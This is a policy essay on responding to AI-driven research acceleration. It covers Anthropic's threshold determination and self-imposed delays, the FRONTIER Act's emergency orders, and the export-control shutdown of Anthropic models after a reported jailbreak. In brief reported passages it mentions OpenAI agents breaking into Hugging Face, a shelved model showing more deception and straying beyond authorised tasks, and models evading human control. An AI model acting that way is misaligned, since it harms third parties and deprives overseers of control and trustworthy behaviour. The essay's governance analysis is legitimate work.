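*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of the filings in which Anthropic told investors about its threshold while it prepared to sell shares to the public. On October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

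The determination rests on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. According to a document about Claude Mythos 5.2 dated the day before, Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Both can be true because the determination concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

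Acting on expectations is sensible here, because a benchmark can show an acceleration only after the company has built the faster-improving models. But outsiders have even less to check than before. Zinner notes that Anthropic names no future models in the filing and doesn't say how large the expected acceleration is or when it will come. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

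These events support the claim that developers can act first. Anthropic made its determination only five days after METR published its assessment, but the company had been studying the underlying data for months. The events give less support to the claim that developers will act on the least evidence. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If a 10% chance of a takeoff is enough to justify a modest step, a company shouldn't wait to take it until it thinks it has more likely than not crossed the threshold. The policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

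### Six weeks and 14 days

On November 30, 20 days after the determination, Anthropic announced two steps that its policy had not specified. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei cited no incident.

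The second step was the 14-day waiting period, which covers only models that advance the frontier and only research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls it an experiment.

Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which implies that about 94% of the delay disappears. The AI Futures Project gets its estimates by using a model of AI progress to compare when a capability arrives with and without a given measure. The results vary widely because the inputs are so uncertain, and the published figure is the median.

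A simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's helps explain how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. During the delay, the company continues its research with its current models. If the next model would have made that research 6% faster, six weeks without it sets the company back only about two and a half days. If the next model would have doubled the pace, the company loses six weeks of progress at the old pace, which takes three weeks to make up at the new one. A delay therefore slows research most when it comes just before a large jump in AI's contribution, so the company has to forecast the jump to time the delay well.

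The 14-day wait does more, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If a company decided that a series of small upgrades did not advance the frontier, it could technically comply with the rule and lose hardly any time.

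A two-week wait that the company repeats for every model probably slows a takeoff more than a single six-week training delay, though the single delay sounds much tougher. The order of severity in the table therefore differs from the order of effectiveness.

Häggström compares the 14-day wait to a barely perceptible drop in speed near the Grand Canyon and estimates the total delay. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of a takeoff from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström calls this optimistic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that as many as six generations are left. Lifland's median of two to four weeks is lower still, which makes sense if research continues with the previous model.

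The two critics draw different conclusions from these small numbers. Lifland considers the wait non-negligible and wants a longer one. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to take any chance of delaying that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day version unless others do too.

Neither calculation measures the main benefit that Anthropic claimed for the training delay. A company can't recall stolen weights, so six weeks of security work before the weights exist could be worth much more than three days of slower progress. I think the delay is easier to defend as a security measure than as a way of pacing AI development. We can therefore learn little from it about how much evidence of acceleration Anthropic would need before accepting a slowdown that required significant sacrifice.

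### OpenAI slowed down for other reasons

OpenAI also exercised restraint in August 2026, after evidence about hacking rather than acceleration. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the measures to the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI was rewriting that framework at the time.

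In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

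OpenAI had plenty of evidence of acceleration that month. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that when the company published figures on how much work its agents were doing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said he hoped for a slowdown. But the company withheld a model because of the alignment tests.

One likely reason is that an alignment failure is easier to act on. The tests identify a particular model, the company already has a standard for releasing it, and it can fix the model or abandon it. Acceleration shows up across many models and teams, so the company has no single product to withhold.

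Developers should consider evidence of acceleration together with the results of alignment tests, because the first changes the estimated probability of a takeoff and the second changes the estimated harm. If a short delay does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 10 units in a takeoff, it is justified when the probability of a takeoff is above 10%. If the models turn out to be deceptive and the delay would therefore prevent 20 units, the threshold falls to 5%. A developer whose model has failed its alignment tests should therefore respond to weaker signs of a takeoff than it would have before the failure.

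### If rivals carry on

The most common objection is that a company slowing down alone would only let another developer take the lead. Anthropic argues in its policy that this could also make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely rivals are to follow. In the earlier invented example, a short delay had a threshold of 10% if it slowed the takeoff and 50% if rivals continued regardless. During a takeoff, the delay prevents a harm of 10 if rivals slow down too, but only 2 if they don't. If q is the chance that they do, the delay prevents an expected harm of 2 + 8q. Subtracting the delay's own cost of 1 leaves a net benefit B of 1 + 8q. Since C is also 1, the threshold C/(B + C) is

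p* = 1/(2 + 8q).

| Chance that rivals follow (q) | Threshold for the delay (p*) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% |

If there is even a one-in-four chance that rivals will follow, a company needs only half as much certainty before slowing its own research. It doesn't have to be sure what its rivals will do, and it may be able to influence them.

Amodei believes that Anthropic already has such influence, through what he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits say they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. It seems plausible that this pressure could lead a rival to publish a risk report or host an outside evaluator. It is much less likely to make a rival postpone its best model, since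 the delay could hurt the company far more than losing a few candidates.

The race to the top also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. The strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, and points out that a company can set an example from second place.

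Stopping altogether might influence others more than a short wait would. Häggström supports a strategy called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which was debated in November 2026. A leading company that gave up its main source of income would be hard to accuse of hype. But if nobody followed, it would have lost its influence, its safety research at the frontier and its access to the evidence. The case for SURA therefore depends on q being much higher for a full stop than for a delay, which no frontier developer has tested.

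Companies can also avoid the problem by slowing down together. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: each company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's October filing, that Anthropic would not limit its pace of development alone. This was slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic accepted a small delay in November without waiting for anyone else.

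### China

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's pause could erase their lead.

The objection is much weaker against the steps that companies have actually taken. If we count the training delay as six weeks, it uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Lifland thinks it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would use up less than 2%. A step that barely slows a company's progress can't also give up much of its lead over China, so it is inconsistent to dismiss the 14-day wait as trivial and also reject it because of China.

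A longer slowdown involves a trade-off. Amodei responds, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter export controls on chips. But a company can't impose those controls, and how long it can reasonably delay depends partly on whether its government does. That is a good reason for a company to choose a 60-day wait over a year's pause, but not much of a reason to do nothing.

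### Competition law

Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone stronger models, they could appear to be doing this. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise proposes combining collective action by the companies with government interventions that help them monitor each other and coordinate.

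Antitrust regulators have reasons to be suspicious when competing developers agree to limit their research. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on superintelligence, but it also says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement to limit only the most capable models would give smaller companies a chance to catch up, whereas a typical cartel protects its members from competition. But if the agreement also included safety rules that only large companies could afford to follow, it might protect those companies from smaller rivals.

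A company can still slow down without asking anyone, for example by moving computing power, restricting a model or waiting 60 days. Publicly offering to wait if rivals do the same may be legally riskier, because it invites them to agree. The legal obstacle to acting together is therefore a poor excuse for postponing the less burdensome steps, though it explains why companies might ask a government to require the more burdensome ones.

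### Commercial interest

Developers are likely to see the evidence first, but they also have the most to lose by acting on it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In November, a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face signed a statement condemning the company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting of it to prospective investors as its "competitive advantage", according to the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

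Days before its stock market debut, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold. The share sale gave it a possible motive to exaggerate acceleration, because investors could place an unusually high value on a company close to building self-improving AI. But Anthropic also wanted to continue its research, which gave it a motive to understate acceleration. It isn't obvious which motive was stronger.

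Anthropic's directors can legally accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The directors can also decide that staying in the lead serves the public purpose best, and the law doesn't specify how they should choose.

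A developer's commercial interest is an argument against letting the company decide, after seeing the evidence, whether it meets the threshold, but doesn't justify a higher threshold for developers. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other developers already pose.

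The company can also change the threshold, and it revised its definition of automated AI research in both April and July 2026. Both revisions may have been improvements, as Anthropic says the concept has been hard to define. But a company that can redefine its trigger as the evidence approaches it has not committed itself to much. It would commit itself to more if it announced, before training its next model, which measurement, and at what level, would make it extend the wait from 14 days to 60. If the measurement then exceeded that level and the company didn't extend the wait, it would have to explain why in public.

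## What the law requires before a government emergency order

Unlike a developer that chooses to slow its own research, a government that orders a slowdown has to prove its case, because the company can challenge the evidence in court. An emergency order (a time-limited order that suspends or restricts an AI model because of an urgent danger) therefore has to meet a legal standard, which may be higher or lower than the government's own evidence threshold.

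### Why governments usually need more evidence

Unlike a voluntary delay, which a company can abandon at any time, a government order is binding. Under the main American proposal, disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. An order also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If the government suspended a widely used model, every business that had built a product on it would need a replacement.

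The company also has rights against the government that it doesn't have against its own board. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, so the government must usually explain its reasons and hear the other side first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court decided how much process is due by weighing the private interest, the government's interest, and the chance that better procedures would prevent a mistake. This test is similar to weighing B against C in the threshold formula.

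Judges can check only the evidence that officials can produce and explain. A minister might be 60% sure of a takeoff after private conversations with trusted researchers and still have no evidence to show a court. The government may then have to wait, even though its own estimate is above its threshold for acting.

Coercion, wide effects and legal rights make a mistaken order more harmful, which raises C. But an order can achieve more than a voluntary delay. In the earlier example, a company needed a 50% chance of a takeoff to justify a short delay if its rivals carried on, but only 10% if they slowed down too. An order that bound every company in the country would at least stop the domestic rivals. A government may therefore need less evidence for a short order that covers everyone than a company needs to delay alone, as long as the government can show its evidence to a court.

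### From suspicion to proof

American law has several standards of proof, which become more demanding as a mistake becomes more harmful.

| Legal standard | Typical use | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable suspicion | A police officer briefly stops someone in the street | 30% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | 45% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Just over 50% |
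| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will | 75% |

Courts rarely attach numbers to these standards, except for the preponderance standard. The other figures are rough averages from a survey of federal judges that the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, and individual judges disagreed widely. Courts usually apply the standards to questions about the past, such as whether someone committed a crime, while an emergency order depends on a forecast.

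Emergency laws often let officials act on weaker evidence if the order is short. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue an order when it has evidence that a source of pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" and a lawsuit would take too long. It doesn't have to prove that anyone has fallen ill, but the order expires after 60 days unless the agency goes to court. In May 2021, the EPA used this power to halt the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with droplets of oil. The owner was already short of money and filed for bankruptcy that July, so even a 60-day order may have permanent effects.

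Aviation law is similar. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately, before any hearing, by declaring an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to challenge that declaration before the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, which must rule on the challenge within five days. The Board must decide the full appeal within 60 days. At that stage the FAA has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, so it can ground an airline on weaker evidence than it needs to keep the airline grounded.

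Other emergency powers have no time limit. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and the order lasted 20 months. The grounding was justified, since investigators linked both crashes to a flight-control system that could repeatedly push the nose down. But the order had no expiry date, so the FAA never had to justify it again.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

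Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as public release, so it could apply to a takeoff that happens entirely inside a company. Most of the bill deals with transparency and audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four colleagues. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

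The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts a model only for particular people or purposes, or only until the company adds a specified safeguard. For example, the order could let customers keep using a model but require the company to stop using it for research. Such an order would do much less harm than a full suspension if the alarm turned out to be false.

Section 8 has two stages.

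| | Provisional order | Final order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding, with facts and reasons |
| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order follows | Yes, under a deferential test |

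Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary can act first but must explain why in writing and then promptly give the company its chance to fix the problem.

The company has ten days after it receives the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the company asks on day 10, the decision may come as late as day 40, and the provisional order expires on day 45 unless a final order replaces it. A faster hearing can make the provisional order expire sooner. If the company asks on day 1 and loses on day 11, the order expires seven days later unless the Secretary issues a final order first. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

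A final order could keep the restrictions in place until day 135, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, which makes routine renewal harder. The Secretary must also lift the order once the company has met the order's conditions or the danger has passed.

The company's protections are weakest in the first 45 days. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges it. A court can't review the evidence until there is a final order, so if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court ever reviews it. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could stop its best model for 45 days, slightly longer than the minimum training delay Anthropic imposed on itself. At most, the Secretary would face questions from Congress, which must receive a copy of the order within three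 days.

Once the order is final, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision sensibly, but doesn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. The order normally stays in force during the case.

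### What "adequate evidence" means

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, but the phrase has a settled meaning in federal contracting, where it means information that supports a reasonable belief that something has happened. An agency needs adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, and normally a preponderance of the evidence to ban one for years. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington likened adequate evidence to probable cause, which is less than a trial requires but more than an uncorroborated accusation. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, and if it kept that meaning, the Secretary would need to be roughly 45% sure.

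The Secretary has to show a "foreseeable and material risk", not a 45% chance of catastrophe, and the bill sets no minimum probability for such a risk. A 2% chance of an attack that would kill thousands might well be material. The Secretary would then need adequate evidence that the 2% chance was real. The standard of proof determines how well the Secretary must support the claim, but not how large the risk has to be, which may matter more.

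The bill also doesn't set a higher standard of proof for a final order than for a provisional one. It does require better documentation. The Secretary must write down the facts and reasons, and must add a technical assessment if the department has published methods for making one. The aviation and contracting rules, by contrast, require more proof before a temporary restriction becomes a lasting one. Congress could do the same here by requiring a preponderance of the evidence for final orders and renewals.

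Under Section 8, the Secretary also bases the emergency finding only on the risk, without weighing the order's downsides. Elsewhere in the bill, auditors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary may decline to issue an order that would do more harm than good, but doesn't have to publish that comparison.

The Secretary of Commerce alone would decide whether to issue an order. Companies could fight a mistaken order in several ways, but nobody could force the Secretary to issue one that was needed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the earlier draft, Bullock (2026) notes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock also argues that a government can't build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. A department without that expertise could miss a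 real takeoff or fail to explain a justified order to a judge.

### Exclusivity and the bill's prospects

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer do so under laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls it used to restrict an Anthropic model in June 2026. But because the rule depends on the reason for the restriction, an official who cited espionage could argue that Section 8 didn't apply.

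The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

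### Would a doubling of research speed be enough?

Suppose the bill were law and the Secretary made an undisputed finding that AI had doubled a company's research speed. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes close to such a finding. The Secretary could issue an order only if that finding met the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk.

| What the definition requires | Does the doubling establish it? |
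| --- | --- |
| A frontier model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Probably, though the order must name the model |
| Dangerous conduct: helping to make or release certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control | No |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| All of that harm from a single incident | No |
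| A material contribution to the harm by the company's work on the model | No, without a known route from the research to the harm |
| A foreseeable and material risk | Not alone |
| A risk that is "present or impending" | No, but it could help |

The most obvious gap is in the definition's requirement of dangerous conduct. A model that helps researchers work twice as fast is doing what the company wanted. Even if the company handed all its research over to AI, the model would not be evading control, because the company would have agreed to this. The process that worries people most about a takeoff could therefore go ahead without meeting this requirement.

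The harm also has to come from one incident. Millions of people losing their jobs over two years because of faster progress would not count. A stock market crash would not count either, because the bill does not treat losses in the value of shares as property damage.

The Secretary could argue more indirectly that today's model might contribute to a catastrophe by helping to build a more dangerous successor. The definition refers to an incident involving "a frontier model", which may not have to be the model the company is using now. But the Secretary would still have to explain what the successor was likely to do and how it could cause that much harm. A general warning that nobody can predict the results of a takeoff would not be enough.

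Evidence of acceleration would be much more useful alongside evidence of dangerous conduct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did very little damage, but a similar attack by more capable agents might cost billions. Suppose evaluators think agents that capable are a year away at the normal pace. If the pace doubles and stays there, they are six months away. The doubling could turn a distant risk into an impending one, though it wouldn't make the attack more harmful.

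The bill leaves unclear how soon the harm must be expected. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending risk of catastrophe, which could include a present risk of an attack next year. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court read a waste-disposal law in a similar way and accepted that a threat must exist now, though people may not feel its effects until later. If courts read the bill that way, the Secretary wouldn't have to wait until an attack was days away.

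### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026.

The Act requires little evidence to investigate a model and more to intervene. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one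 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A doubling of research speed might justify an evaluation, because the Act's preamble lists models that train other models among the possible systemic risks. The doubling would be a weak basis for withdrawing a model unless the Commission could say what harm it expected. The Act largely exempts research and development before a company puts a model on the market, so if a Californian company used its best model only for its own research, the Commission might have no model on the market to withdraw.

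In July 2024, the British government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it didn't propose a power to halt one. Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatening serious damage to human welfare or security is happening or about to happen. Faster research would not meet this test either, for much the same reason it fails under Section 8. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them.

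### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a power to block models that present an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would be easier to use against a takeoff because it would cover training and internal use as well as release. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei adds that officials should follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

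This test has no minimum number of deaths, and the harm doesn't have to be imminent or come from a single incident. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, thresholds would also block models that become more capable without matching gains in safety and security. Under that rule, the government could stop a training run because the company's precautions had fallen behind its models' capabilities, even if nobody could describe the likely disaster. A doubling of research speed would be relevant evidence because precautions fall behind sooner when capabilities grow faster.

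A looser test also makes abuse easier. An official who disliked a company could more easily call a risk unacceptable than show that more than 50 people might die in one incident. Lifland sees many serious problems with the power but still supports it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait avoids most of this argument. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

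The wait would apply whether or not a takeoff was under way, much as a speed limit applies even on an empty road. To enforce it, the government would only have to show that the company had a much more capable model and was using it for prohibited research. Legislators would weigh the evidence about takeoffs once, when they passed the law, so officials wouldn't have to prove an emergency each time they enforced it.

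But the wait would burden companies with every major model, including those that posed no danger, so it is justified only if the burden is fairly small. Anthropic's 14-day version reduces the burden by letting safety and security staff use the new model immediately. The law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities" and decide what counts as improving a future model. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. An inspector would have to distinguish these jobs from prohibited research, and some work would be hard to classify because it makes a model both safer and more capable.

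Congress could let acceleration alone justify a restriction by instructing the agency to consider the pace of progress when deciding whether to extend the wait. A measured doubling might then be reason enough to go from 90 days to 180. A court would ask whether the extension was reasonable given the law's purpose, which is much easier to show than an impending catastrophe. Section 8 as written doesn't make acceleration a ground for restriction.

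A state might act before Congress does. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed "speed limits" on AI development. Amodei thinks states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees, at least for rules about frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A limit on the speed of AI research doesn't clearly fall into any of these areas, so California might be able to keep one even if Congress passed the bill. Companies could still argue in court that one state shouldn't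 set the pace of research for the whole country.

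## A government order issued on undisclosed evidence

In June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model offline by using export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad, against two new Anthropic models. The order was about misuse by hackers and foreign spies, not a takeoff. Officials had to decide within about a day, using a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose and evidence that outsiders couldn't see. Because the FRONTIER Act isn't law, officials who suspected a takeoff today would be in much the same position.

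### Three days from release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, Fortune (2026) reported. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder.

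On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

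Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no facts to support this, and a Bloomberg story, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), noted that Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

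Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It believed it had reviewed the report behind the order, and said that the software flaws in the report were minor and that other public models could find them too. David Sacks, defending the government, agreed that a jailbreak existed but described it as far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model.

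Technical staff from Anthropic and the government then met repeatedly. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but only users the government had approved could access it. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

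By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

### What the statute demanded

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. It lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or another listed country. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial,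 so the requirement came close to a ban.

The regulation sets no minimum for how probable or harmful the diversion must be, and BIS doesn't have to show that a control would do more good than harm. Officials therefore choose their own evidence threshold and don't have to disclose it. They can act on a risk that a listed country's military intelligence agency will get the item, even if they don't say what the agency would do with it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that officials didn't explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses Fable or Mythos made possible. The regulation also covers only certain countries, but the order treated a nurse in Canada the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Officials could reply that a spy can easily pose as a Canadian nurse online, but they didn't make that argument in the letter.

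The second provision, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, the government should identify such technology through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. The departments must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The answers largely determine B, the benefit of acting on a real danger, and C, the cost of a false alarm.

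In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. S&P Global (2026) reported him as saying that letters of this kind don't necessarily follow the process for licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. That may be correct under the regulation, but it leaves open whether Commerce could use the statute's interim controls on technology that no interagency process had identified. Four House members from both parties had raised that question in June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), and had also asked what "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

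Using a model may not even count as an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user receives only an answer. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access because the existing rules hadn't traditionally covered it.

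The government has reasonable replies. Export law defines "technology" broadly enough that a dangerous answer from a model might qualify. Foreign laboratories can also collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train a rival model, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes the government's broader case that export controls have always covered intangible technology. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay was more doubtful about the authority.

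### Who could check the evidence

Courts normally require a federal agency to show that it had good reasons for a decision. Congress exempted export controls from that review, as the statute's text in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or plainly exceeds the statute. But in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the statutory argument succeeds only if the agency has broken a clear and mandatory limit. A judge could therefore have asked whether use of a model is an export, but probably not whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the order.

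The one customer lawsuit ended without a ruling on either question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026), but it dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers objected that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

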